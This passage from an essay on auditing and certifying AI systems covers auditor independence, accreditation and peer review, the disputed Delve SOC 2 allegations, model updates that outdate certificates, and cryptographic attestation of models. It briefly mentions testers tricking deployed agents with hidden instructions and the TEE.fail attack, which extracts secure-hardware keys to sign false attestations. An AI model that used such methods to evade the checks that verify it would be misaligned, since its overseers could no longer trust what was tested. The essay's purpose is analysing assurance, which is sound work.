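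The accord is still better than having no outside auditor. The board committee's role is particularly useful because managers find it harder to silence an auditor who reports to independent directors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling the agreement only "a start". A sensible next step would be for each board committee to choose the auditor and agree the fee, as the audit committees of US-listed companies already do for their accounts. The company would still pay, but the managers being audited would not choose the auditor.

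### Remedies and their costs

Larger changes would take the choice or the money away from the company altogether.

| Remedy | What it changes | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fees | The auditor's pay no longer depends on pleasing one client | Somebody has to collect the money and set a fee that covers the work |
| Assignment by a regulator | The client cannot shop for leniency | The regulator needs legal power, expertise and enough assessors to choose from |
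| Rotation | The auditor has less future business to protect | Each new auditor has to learn the system from the beginning |
| Disclosure | Readers can see fees, other contracts and limits on scope | The incentive remains, and readers have to know what to make of it |
| Public funding | The client's money no longer matters | Taxpayers bear the cost, and governments have interests too |

Rotation on its own is the weakest of these. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent widespread false reporting, probably because the plant also chose the next auditor. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified for mandatory rotation before Congress reformed company audits in 2002, but the reform did not include it.

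Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and could begin at once. The most valuable disclosure would be a list of every audit a vendor has started, including those it abandoned, because a clinic would then know if a pass came on the vendor's fifth attempt. New York's attorney general tried another cheap way to discourage shopping for favorable ratings in 2008, through an agreement that required rating agencies to charge upfront. An agency paid before it gives an opinion has less reason to please the client, though it may still hope for the next job.

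A publicly funded assessor takes no fee from the developer but may still depend on it. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body, yet it largely needs developers' cooperation to test models before release, as METR does. Anthropic gave METR deeper access in the autumn even after METR had criticised Anthropic's February risk report, which is mildly reassuring. But a developer could punish a critical evaluator by no longer inviting it, and outsiders might never learn why. An assessor's right of access therefore matters at least as much as who funds it.

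Money should not be the main obstacle for the largest developers. METR's autumn assessment took a little over half a person-year, which would cost about $210,000 at an assumed $400,000 per person-year. That is about 0.04% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to face SB 53's strictest duties. The same bill could be ruinous for a small scribe vendor. Desai warns that smaller firms will go without assurance if it is too expensive for them.

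Combining pooled fees with assigned testers is probably the best remedy for products like scribes, and it might not need a new law, because a large buyer can make both a condition of sale. Supply Ontario, for example, could have charged every applicant the same fee, assigned a tester at random and had a second tester repeat one test in five. Vendors would have had to accept this to get on the list, and clinicians would have had a list based on results from testers that vendors had neither chosen nor paid directly.

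## Who vouches for the assessor

Random assignment would stop vendors from choosing a lenient tester, but the tester might still be incompetent, and a clinic manager is no better at judging testers than at judging scribes. So other organisations check the assessors, and further organisations check those. Certifiers, accountants and the EU's notified bodies all work under such systems, but the final checker is different in each.

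### Certifiers and accreditation bodies

The certifier behind the clinic's ISO/IEC 42001 mark should follow ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for organisations that certify management systems. It sets requirements for impartiality, auditors' competence, audit length and complaint handling. In 2025 ISO and IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for certifiers of AI management systems that covers what their auditors need to know about AI. A certifier that follows these standards audits the vendor before certifying it, checks it at least once a year and repeats the full audit in the third year.

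A national accreditation body checks the certifier. UKAS does this in the United Kingdom, while several private bodies compete for the work in the United States. Accreditation bodies follow another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Their assessors read the certifier's procedures and some of its client files, interview its staff, and watch a few of its audits. Colleagues who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit the certifier. An accreditation lasts at most five years, and the assessors normally visit at least every two years. If they find serious faults, the accreditation body can suspend, narrow or withdraw the accreditation.

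Accreditation bodies check one another. At least once every four years, a team from other accreditation bodies examines a body's files and watches it assess a certifier. Bodies that pass can join a mutual recognition arrangement, in which each member treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. IAF ran these arrangements for certifiers and ILAC ran them for laboratories until the two merged into Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, which began operating in January 2026.

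Accreditation bodies evaluate one another, and no higher body in the system oversees them. EU law adds some outside authority by requiring each member state to appoint a single accreditation body, which may not seek a profit or compete with its counterparts abroad. Peer evaluators can catch an incompetent member, but they are less likely to notice a weakness they share, because they all work from the same standards and all benefit when buyers trust accreditation.

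There is also less evidence higher up the chain. Suppose a certifier audits 400 vendors a year and the accreditation body watches four of those audits. There is a 1% chance that the body watched the audit of the clinic's vendor, and the certifier knew which audits were being watched. By comparison, the unannounced back-checks in Gujarat covered 20% of readings.

Accreditation is also voluntary for most certificates. An unaccredited firm can lawfully sell an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the vendor that buys it can use the same wording on its website as a vendor certified by an accredited firm.

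### Accountants and peer review

Only licensed accounting firms may issue SOC 2 reports. In the United States, state boards of accountancy grant the licences and can revoke them. While a firm is licensed, the main check on the quality of its work is peer review, in which accountants from another firm examine its procedures and some of its files. Reviews happen every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). AICPA members in public practice must belong to a firm that takes part in peer review if the firm does this kind of work, according to Illinois CPA Society's *Peer Review Enrollment*. Firms generally choose and pay their own reviewers, so reviewers have the same conflict of interest as auditors whom vendors choose and pay.

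Administering entities, many of them state accountants' societies, run the peer reviews. They also re-examine some of the reviews, including 200 in 2023, according to AICPA's *Annual Report on Oversight*. Members of an AICPA task force ordinarily inspect each entity every other year. States can monitor the process too. New York's oversight committee found in its report for 2025 that public records of peer reviews sometimes appeared late or contained errors (New York State Education Department, 2026). These problems matter because a buyer would consult those records. Plante Moran's *Why a high-quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) recommends looking up a firm's status in the AICPA's database and asking the firm for its latest peer review report.

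A listing in that database can mean less than it seems to. Pearlman explains in *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* that a new firm's first review is ordinarily due 18 months after it enrols. Until then, the firm can truthfully call itself enrolled even though nobody has looked at its work. People who expect a bad review could also close their firm and open another.

Peer review has failed before, even among the largest accounting firms. Around the time of Enron's collapse, Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen and gave it a clean report. In 2002, Congress created the PCAOB, a public inspector for the auditors of listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and others at least every three years. It does not cover SOC 2 reports, so peer review is still the main check on a scribe vendor's auditor.

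### Notified bodies

The EU's system relies more on governments. A company that wants to become a notified body under the AI Act applies to a national authority, which examines its competence, independence, staff and insurance. The authority may rely on an accreditation certificate for much of this. It then informs the European Commission and the other member states, which have two weeks to object if the application included a certificate and two months if it did not. The company may not start work until that time has passed.

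The national authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can investigate a body whose competence is in doubt, and can remove it if the member state refuses to act. The Act, as adopted in 2024, requires authorities to monitor notified bodies but does not set an interval. EU law on medical devices is stricter, partly because of the PIP breast-implant scandal. Under that law, experts from the Commission and other countries join the first assessment, and the national authority checks each body at least once a year.

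| | ISO certificate | SOC 2 report | EU AI Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Certification body | Accounting firm | Notified body |
| Who checks the assessor | Accreditation body | Another accounting firm | National authority, often with the help of accreditation |
| How often | Visits at least every two years | Every three years | No fixed interval |
| Who checks the checker | Other accreditation bodies, at least every four years | Administering entities, which the AICPA inspects | The Commission and other member states |
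| Where the series ends | In a circle of peers | With state licensing boards | With public authorities and the courts |

A state board or the Commission, at the end of its chain, knows less about any particular scribe than the auditor did. It is useful because it can put a bad assessor out of business, and can learn about one from complaints and news reports as well as from the assessor's own files. Without that outside information, a regulator only repeats what the lower levels have told it.

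### The accusations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. It reported having more than 1,700 customers in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, and The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* puts its valuation at $300 million.

In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed hundreds of Delve's customers to say that the company had left a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports open to the public. The sender also claimed that Delve, not the auditors, had written the reports. Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, told customers this was false, but conceded that human error had exposed a document with links to draft audit reports. In March 2026 a former customer using the pseudonym DeepDelver published *Delve* (2026), a long analysis of the leaked files that accused the company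 of fraud.

*SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (Chio, 2026) reports a famous figure from that analysis, the allegation that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were "nearly identical". DeepDelver's count shows only that 493 of the 494 contained the same sentence about software that scans employees' devices. That sentence comes from the section in which a company describes its own system, so customers who started from the same template would share it even if their auditors had been thorough.

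The section with the auditors' tests provides stronger evidence. All 259 Type II reports had the same results for four controls. In each, the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data, because no customer had left during the period. No company had changed the roles of key staff or had a security incident either, and the sentence about incidents was missing the same word every time. If each company independently had just a 5% chance of losing a customer during a three-month audit period, the probability that none of the 259 lost one would be about 1 in 600,000.

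It is much more likely that somebody wrote the results in advance. That alone would not prove fraud, because the spreadsheet linked to drafts, which an auditor could have corrected before signing. DeepDelver replies that the signed versions were the same. For one company, Ziina, the only difference the analysis found was a digital signature. Some drafts also contained the auditor's tests and conclusions before the customer had filled in its own description.

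According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's customers over the previous six months had used one of two audit firms, Accorp for SOC 2 or Gradient for ISO 27001. DeepDelver alleges that both firms work from India behind nominal US addresses and sign whatever Delve gives them. Their location is not evidence of bad auditing, but it would matter if Delve had told customers the firms were American. The alleged price is more informative, because DeepDelver says a Gradient director offered to arrange both audits for less than $2,000 in total, which would not pay for many days of an auditor's time. Development Corporate reports that Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve.

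Delve also rejects the accusations. It says that independent, licensed firms test the controls and issue the reports, that shared wording is normal when companies use standard controls, and that its ready-made board minutes are templates for customers to edit. In a later statement, Delve wrote that it does not fake evidence or "sign audit reports or certifications".

Both sides therefore accept that Delve gave customers draft reports built from templates, but they disagree about what the auditors did next. Delve's denial that it signed anything could be true without answering the main accusation, because a report that an auditor signs without testing is worthless no matter who wrote it.

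In early April, Kaushik apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* and said the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standards. Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet those standards, offering free re-audits and halting any automation that touched auditors' work. These steps suggest that something needed fixing, although a company under public attack might take them anyway. Kaushik also said that an attacker had become a customer under false pretences, stolen the spreadsheet and used it in a smear campaign. This may be true, and it gives reason to be wary of what DeepDelver chose to show. But the claim that the spreadsheet was stolen also supports its authenticity.

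DeepDelver is an awkward witness in other ways. The author is anonymous and admits to adopting minutes of a board meeting that never took place, and to keeping quiet when buyers received false answers in questionnaires. Because these admissions embarrass the author, they make the account of what customers did more believable. They provide less support for claims about what Delve's managers knew.

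### What has happened since

Delve disappeared from the directory of Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it. One of the founders described this as parting ways. The AICPA, which can't revoke licences itself, said it was looking into the allegations. It said it would act against members if auditors had broken professional standards, had no licence or hadn't enrolled in peer review, and that it refers unlicensed firms to state boards where appropriate.

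None of this proves that Delve or its auditors did anything wrong. Chio wrote in late May that the allegations remained unproven. Chio runs a company that sells vendor-risk software and stands to benefit if readers lose faith in SOC 2.

The clearest change has been to peer review. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes an alert sent in May, warning reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough. When a reviewer sees signs of trouble, such as impossibly quick audits, they may compare several files, often about five, from different partners. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the audits probably do not meet professional standards. AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of such reviews from 1 June.

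### The malware at LiteLLM

LiteLLM makes popular open-source software that connects applications to many language models. In March 2026, soon after DeepDelver's article appeared, attackers got malware into the software through other software it relied on. The malware stole login credentials and used them to reach more accounts. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) recounts that a researcher discovered the malware when a bug in it crashed his computer. On 25 March, LiteLLM's website still displayed SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications it had obtained through Delve.

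The attack is weak evidence for the accusations, although many people took it as confirmation. An auditor who tests a sample of controls cannot promise that no supplier will pass on malware. If such attacks hit 2% of properly audited companies a year and 4% of the rest, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a company's audit was a sham would raise that to 67% after learning of an attack. DeepDelver's comparison of the reports is much better evidence.

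A clinic's scribe vendor might send its requests through LiteLLM or another component the clinic has never heard of. The clinic would then depend on the component supplier's certificates too, and would have no reason to look for them.

LiteLLM dropped Delve. According to AllMind's *Popular AI gateway startup LiteLLM ditches controversial startup Delve*, LiteLLM's chief technology officer said the company would get recertified through Vanta, a Delve competitor, and hire an independent auditor to verify its controls. This sensible response came from a customer reading the news rather than from any of the bodies that oversee auditors.

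### Which layer should have noticed

If the allegations are true, Delve's customers were best placed to check their own files, because they knew whether they had held the board meetings recorded there. But they wanted the certificate, and DeepDelver's own company said nothing while the certificate was still helping it close sales.

Some buyers apparently did notice something. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large companies never opened the SOC 2 report, while stricter ones asked for the documents behind it, such as the results of a penetration test that had never happened. Several sales fell through as a result. But each buyer would normally see one vendor's report at a time, and template text looks like ordinary prose when there is no second copy to compare it with.

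Peer reviewers were in the best position to find that second copy because they are allowed to see a firm's confidential files. But a reviewer who reads only one SOC 2 file cannot discover copying. If a firm copies half its reports from one template, a random sample of five has about an 81% chance of including at least two copies. The chance drops to 26% if the firm copies only a fifth of its reports, but a firm that copied nearly all of them would almost certainly be caught. The AICPA's new advice is therefore an improvement, though it came late. Reviews happen only every three years, so a firm can issue hundreds of reports between them, and a new firm may not have been reviewed yet.

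In February, weeks before DeepDelver's article, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) reported accountants' worries about quick, cheap reports. In April, Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* (2026) warned auditors about contracts with software providers that limit their control over scope, timing or evidence. But general worries about the market don't identify a particular firm, and as far as the public can tell, it took a leak for hundreds of reports to be compared side by side.

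The AICPA could do the same thing without a leak by requiring firms to deposit their SOC 2 reports confidentially and comparing the text by computer. This would cost little, but it would catch only lazy copying, because a language model could easily write 494 differently worded reports on audits that never took place. A reviewer would have to call the audited company and repeat some of the tests to find such reports.

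For the ISO 27001 certificates, an accreditation body would check the certifier, if the certifier had one. An accreditation assessor who watched an audit would at least know that it took place, which someone reading only the finished files would not. But watching one audit would not reveal whether the certifier skips others.

### New laws on AI auditors

SOC 2 auditors have a licensing board, but no one has been required to license the people who assess AI models. Three US states passed laws in 2026 that begin to change this. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises them. The coalition is an advocacy group that commented on the Illinois bill and testified on the Californian ones.

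| Law | What it does | Who may do the audits |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Tells a state agency to convene working groups on standards for independent verification organisations, which would check AI developers' compliance with the law | Organisations that meet the standards the groups produce |
| California, AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors | Only registered people and companies |
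| Illinois, SB 315 | Requires frontier developers to have an audit every year, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication | An independent third party |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Tells a state commission to study how to license AI auditors and recommend legislation | Nobody yet; a licensing bill could follow in early 2027 |

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both Californian bills on 9 September. Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, reports that AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, had signed SB 315 in July.

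California's register could become the most powerful of these measures, because AB 1405 bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Removal would end an auditor's business in the state, whereas an ISO certifier that loses its accreditation can keep selling certificates. How much the register protects users depends on whether officials look for bad auditors. New York City's experience with hiring tools is discouraging, because the responsible department could investigate without a complaint but rarely did.

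Newsom has called for federal rules. One proposal, the VET AI Act, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside evaluators and set up a committee to recommend what qualifications they should have, which the White House accord leaves open. Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito first introduced the bill in 2024. Any bill that Congress does not pass before the current session ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

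### Whether Illinois moved too early

Illinois has ordered developers to hire auditors for frontier models, but the profession barely exists. These auditors have no agreed training, no exam and no record of past performance, and METR's work at Anthropic showed that there is no settled method for answering some of the hardest questions. Developers may pay for reports that mean little but still reassure the public.

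Few people train for a job that has no customers, but a guaranteed yearly audit should attract people to AI auditing. Corporate buyers' demand for SOC 2 reports created an auditing industry even though no law required the reports. AI auditing also wouldn't need many specialists. METR's autumn assessment took a little over half a person-year, so even if ten developers each needed an audit ten times as large, about 50 people working full-time could do all the work. Finding 50 people is possible, although many of the best qualified will have worked for the companies they would audit, or hope to.

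So the shortage of people is probably temporary. The harder problem is that the market supplies whatever the customer will accept, and here the customer is the developer. Legal requirements created plenty of work for Gujarat's pollution auditors and New York City's auditors of hiring tools without making their reports reliable. If DeepDelver is right, demand for SOC 2 reports supported both careful accounting firms and an operation that mass-produced fake reports, and for months their customers could not tell them apart.

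California has started with standards and a register, but neither of its new laws, as the Transparency Coalition describes them, requires a developer to hire an auditor. Illinois does require this but has no register. It could use California's once that is running instead of building its own.

Until then, Illinois would do best to focus the first audits on facts that auditors can already check, such as whether a developer ran the tests it promised in its safety framework. A state official with the right of access could also repeat part of each audit. If the official found an undisclosed test result that the auditor had missed, this would expose a failing that no exam would reveal. Peer review would be a weaker check because the market has so few firms that a handful of rivals or former colleagues would be grading one another.

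## Whether the certificate still fits the system in use

An auditor who examines an AI scribe in March can report only on the version that existed then. Vendors often update their products, and developers often update the models those vendors rent. Anthropic published system cards for three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate runs for three years. An attestation can therefore accurately describe a product that is no longer sold.

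### One update to the scribe

Suppose the clinic's vendor built its scribe on version A of a developer's model. In March, an outside tester played 5,000 recorded consultations to the scribe and found four notes with an invented drug. In November, the developer releases version B and sets a date for switching off version A. The vendor moves to version B, rewrites the instructions it sends with each recording, and adds a tool that lets the model look up the patient's prescriptions. The developer has also changed its safety filters. The scribe still looks the same to the doctors.

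| Attestation | After the update | Who has to hear about the change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's model card | Describes version A only | The public, if SB 53 covers version B |
| Outside test of the notes | No longer covers the scribe in use | Nobody, unless a contract requires it |
| SOC 2 Type II report | Still true of a past period | Readers of the next report, which must describe significant changes |
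| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Still valid, because it covers how the vendor manages its AI | The certifier, if the management system or its scope changes significantly |

The outside test loses the most value as evidence. Version B might invent drugs more often or less often, and the new tool could cause an error that the tester never looked for, such as copying an old prescription into today's note. The ISO certificate reasonably remains valid, because handling updates is part of a management system's purpose. If the vendor's procedures require a new accuracy test before each release, and the vendor ran one, the clinic still has some evidence about the notes, though it is now first-party evidence.

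Few laws would require anyone to tell the clinic that the model has changed. European data protection law comes closest, because a vendor that passes patient data to a new subcontractor must inform the clinic beforehand and let it object. This would cover a move to a different developer, but probably not a new version from the same one. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep their documentation up to date for companies that build on them, so the vendor should hear about version B even if the clinic doesn't. A clinic that wants to know should ask for notice of model changes in its contract.

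### Changes that nobody announces

The vendor itself may not notice a change. Some developers offer both a dated version of a model and a general name that always leads to the latest one. A vendor that uses the general name can get a new model overnight. The vendor may also depend on components from other suppliers, as LiteLLM's customers did.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou showed in 2023 how much a test result can change between versions of a model. They asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and accuracy fell from 98% to 2%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version nearly always answered yes and the June version nearly always answered no, so neither seems to have been working out the answers. The March score was therefore a poor measure of the model's ability to identify primes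 even before the update, which changed the model's usual answer much more than its ability.

An attestation can also stop fitting a system whose files haven't changed, for example when new drugs come onto the market or new patients have accents that the test recordings lacked. Chan and colleagues point out that claims about an agent's future behaviour could become outdated the longer it operates. Each running copy of an agent can have its own memory and tools, so they think a certificate should be tied to the particular copy someone is dealing with, and that the issuer should be able to revoke the certificate.

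The clinic can cause the mismatch too. If it starts using the scribe for telephone calls in Portuguese, the March test may not apply, even though the vendor has changed nothing.

Old evidence is usually still useful. In the earlier example, 700 of the 1,000 scribes on the market are fit. Suppose each major update breaks 35 fit scribes and repairs 35 unfit ones. A manager who knows that a scribe passed its audit can be 95% confident that it is fit before any updates, 91% after one, and 79% after six. With further updates, that confidence approaches 70%, the share of fit scribes on the market, which is what it would be without the audit. Testimony weakens in the same way as it passes along Laplace's chain of witnesses.

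### Deciding in advance which changes matter

A yearly surveillance audit can easily miss an untested update. If the vendor has released six versions since the last visit, an auditor who checks two at random has a one-in-three chance of finding a single release that skipped its accuracy test. Doctors may also have been using that release for months before the audit.

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. A customer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties. These rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, the provider will usually judge whether its own change was substantial, much as OpenAI judged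 whether its own safeguards applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

A medical device manufacturer normally has to apply again to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is slow for AI software that manufacturers retrain on new data. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA authorise a plan for future changes, called a predetermined change control plan, together with the device.

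The FDA's guidance asks for three parts, which a maker of software that spots strokes on brain scans might fill in like this:

1. **The planned modifications.** The company will retrain the software to read scans from two more makes of scanner.
2. **The protocol.** The company sets out how it will collect the scans, retrain the software and test the result. It will release the new version only if that version finds at least 90% of strokes and raises false alarms on at most 10% of healthy scans.
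3. **The impact assessment.** Retraining might make the software worse on the old scanners, so the company will test those again too.

If the new version meets the criteria, the company can release it without a new application. If the company wants the software to detect tumours as well, it has to apply to the FDA again.

The main strength of such a plan is that the company commits to a pass mark before it sees the test results. Its weakness is that the company usually runs the tests itself, and the FDA does not review each result before release. The plan also works better for a manufacturer that controls its own model than for a vendor that rents one, because the vendor can't describe what another company will release next year.

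AI scribes are generally sold in the United States as documentation software, outside this system, but a scribe vendor could copy the idea. Its contracts could promise that it will switch to a new model only after testing it on 5,000 recordings and finding an invented drug in no more than five of the notes. A model that made this error in two notes per thousand, twice the permitted rate, would have only about a 7% chance of passing.

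### Retesting every three months

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. According to Fieldguide, a software company that holds the certificate, testers try to trick the deployed product with hidden instructions and check whether it leaks data or invents citations. They repeat the technical tests every quarter, and the product needs recertification every year. Fieldguide has a commercial interest in praising the standard, but its reason for frequent retesting is sound. Vendors keep changing models and instructions, so a year-old pass may be weak evidence about today's product.

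In October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that, according to Desai, pairs SOC 2 examinations with AIUC-1 certification. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It is still a pilot, and Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

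The pairing fills a gap, because a SOC 2 auditor looks mainly at the vendor's controls, while AIUC tests what the product does. But the vendor still decides which agent to submit and chooses its own auditor, and AIUC accredits those auditors. The standard also changes every quarter, which is a sensible way to keep up with new attacks but means that a January pass and a July pass may not be for the same test.

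Even quarterly testing can leave the version in use untested much of the time. Suppose a vendor makes six significant changes a year at random times. On a randomly chosen day, the chance that the latest test covers the version in use is about 17% with yearly testing, 52% with quarterly testing and 79% with monthly testing. Testing each significant change before release would avoid this gap. That is feasible for automated tests, but expensive if doctors have to read the notes.

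### Tying an attestation to a file

All these procedures depend on someone noticing a change and admitting to it. Cryptography can make some changes detectable even if no one admits to them.

The basic tool is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in a model of many gigabytes produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a tester publishes the hash of the model it tested, anyone with a copy of the file can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches.

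A digital signature links the hash to the tester, who signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Developers who publish models for download can sign them the same way, so that users can tell if someone has tampered with a copy.

This does not yet help the clinic, because the model runs on someone else's servers and the clinic never sees the file. Remote attestation is meant for this situation. (Engineers use "attestation" here for a statement signed by a chip, with no human reviewer.) It works roughly as follows:

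1. The server starts a program inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the server's owner should not be able to read or change it.
2. The chip hashes the program and the basic software beneath it.
3. The chip signs those hashes with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract.
4. The user's computer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hashes with those of a program that experts have inspected.
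5. If everything matches, the user's computer encrypts its data so that only the sealed program can read it.

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests inside such hardware. The developer submits an encrypted model and the auditor submits an encrypted test, so neither sees the other's secrets. The sealed program runs the test and produces a signed statement that ties the hashes of the model and the test to the score. The statement goes into a public log. When somebody later uses the model, another sealed program checks the model's hash against the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the model, the question and the score.

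The prototype ran a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on Amazon's hardware. Processing 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80, compared with 12 cents on an ordinary graphics chip. It wrote fewer than two tokens a second, so a 500-token clinical note would take about four and a half minutes. Most of the extra cost came from using ordinary processors rather than graphics chips, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that secure graphics chips could cut the overhead to about five times.

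| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | This file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier | Who made the file and whether it is any good |
| Signature | Someone with the secret key signed this hash | Whether a thief has the key, or the signer checked anything |
| Remote attestation | A chip with the maker's key started this code | Whether the code is sound, or somebody has extracted the key |
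| Public log | Somebody published this statement, and nobody has altered it since | Whether the statement is true |
| Audit in secure hardware | This model got this score on this test | Whether it was the right test |

These guarantees apply only to what went into the hash. With a scribe, the vendor's servers send the recordings to the model, so the vendor would receive the proof. For the clinic to have similar proof about the notes, the vendor's speech recognition, instructions and lookup tool would also have to run in attested hardware. Even a perfect match would only show that the clinic was using the system somebody tested. One of the prototype's tests was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the clinic could learn very little from an MMLU score about whether the scribe invents drugs.

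The protocol allows a developer to test a compressed model and then serve the full one, with proof that the first came from the second. That proof does not show that the two models behave alike. In the prototype, the researchers compressed the model to fit it into the hardware. The compressed model answered 51.4% of the exam questions correctly, while the uncompressed one, which also had more room for text, answered 58.9% correctly.

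Users also have to trust the chip maker. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract the keys that Intel's and AMD's secure hardware depends on. With a stolen key, an attacker can sign a false statement about any program. Running the audit on several makers' hardware would help, because users could choose which signature to believe, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the model from.

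### DigiNotar

An attacker who gains the ability to sign certificates does more damage than a single bad audit, because everything signed by that issuer becomes suspect. This happened in 2011 to DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority.

When a browser connects to a bank, the site presents a web certificate, a small signed file confirming that a particular key belongs to that site. Certificate authorities sign these files, and each browser comes with a list of authorities it trusts. *Rapport Evaluatie PKI*, Logica Business Consulting's evaluation for the Dutch government, reported that Microsoft's Internet Explorer trusted more than 100 of them at the time. Any of them could sign a certificate for almost any site, so an authority that Google had never dealt with could sign one for google.com. If each of 100 authorities had an independent 1% chance of a serious break-in each year, the chance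 of at least one break-in a year would be 63%.

DigiNotar had passed its audits. In its *Independent Auditors' Report* (2008), PricewaterhouseCoopers agreed with management that DigiNotar had maintained effective controls over its keys and its most stringent type of web certificate, except that these certificates lacked a field for the customer's type of business. It also warned that later changes could invalidate its conclusions. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2010) then certified DigiNotar's management system from 1 November 2010 until 1 November 2013, with yearly surveillance audits.

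An intruder got into DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, less than eight months into that period. According to Fox-IT's *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report of the security firm that investigated, the intruder tunnelled from there to the servers that issued certificates and created the first false one on 10 July. The intruder eventually controlled all eight of those servers. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, and there may have been more. The intruder had tampered with the activity records, which were stored on the same servers, so the absence of suspicious entries could not rule out misuse.

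DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, when staff repaired a routine automated test and it showed certificates that did not match the company's records. The company revoked the false certificates it found, hired a security firm and thought it had contained the break-in, but it had missed a certificate for google.com. Somebody used this certificate to intercept traffic meant for Google from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. DigiNotar did not tell its auditor or the body that ran the government's certificate system about the break-in, although Logica found that it was obliged to.

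The public found out on 28 August, when a Gmail user in Iran asked on a Google support forum why the Chrome browser was showing a warning. Chrome had a built-in extra check for Google's own sites, which used independent information about which certificates were genuine, so it rejected a certificate that an ordinary check would have accepted.

The damage then spread to DigiNotar's honest customers. The intruder might have made certificates that matched real ones down to the serial number, so nobody could safely rely on any certificate from the affected servers. The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers did the same. DigiNotar was bankrupt by 20 September. Dutch ministries, notaries and bailiffs had to replace their certificates, although most had no connection to Google or Iran. A court rejected a request from professional bodies for notaries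 and bailiffs to let their members keep their old signing certificates until new ones arrived.

### What the audits had missed

The Dutch telecoms regulator OPTA supervised DigiNotar's certificates for legally binding electronic signatures, but not its web certificates. OPTA nevertheless ended the company's registration, explaining in its *Besluit van het college van de Onafhankelijke Post en Telecommunicatie Autoriteit* (2012) that one username and a weak password gave access to the servers for both kinds of certificate. DigiNotar's bankruptcy trustee objected that no audit had criticised this arrangement. OPTA answered that an auditor's failure to criticise a security measure does not show that the measure was adequate.

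Participants on a mailing list run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, discussed whether to blame DigiNotar's auditor. Schultze (2011) began the thread, *DigiNotar EV and Auditor Accountability*, by asking whether Mozilla would keep accepting PricewaterhouseCoopers' audits. Another participant, Jean-Marc Desperrier, thought that either the standard allowed a company to pass with serious weaknesses, DigiNotar had hidden things, or the auditors had done a bad job.

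Logica Business Consulting found support for the first explanation. Auditors were required to assess the management system and only sampled the technical protections. Their reports listed the faults they found but not the tests they ran, so a reader could not tell whether a protection with no listed fault had passed or had never been checked. Logica also thought that any assurance about the next three years could only be limited. The auditors may still have made mistakes, but these limits show why a valid certificate was weak evidence that DigiNotar could keep an intruder out.

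### Public certificate logs

Better audits might have helped, but the largest reform let outsiders check certificates themselves. Laurie's *Certificate Transparency* begins its account of the system with DigiNotar. Google opened the first public log in March 2013, according to the Certificate Transparency project's website.

An authority now sends each new web certificate to public logs, whose operators return a signed promise to include it. The log's software hashes the certificates in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains, which the operator signs and publishes. Altering or deleting an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had kept an earlier one could detect the change. Proving that a particular certificate is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 hashes.

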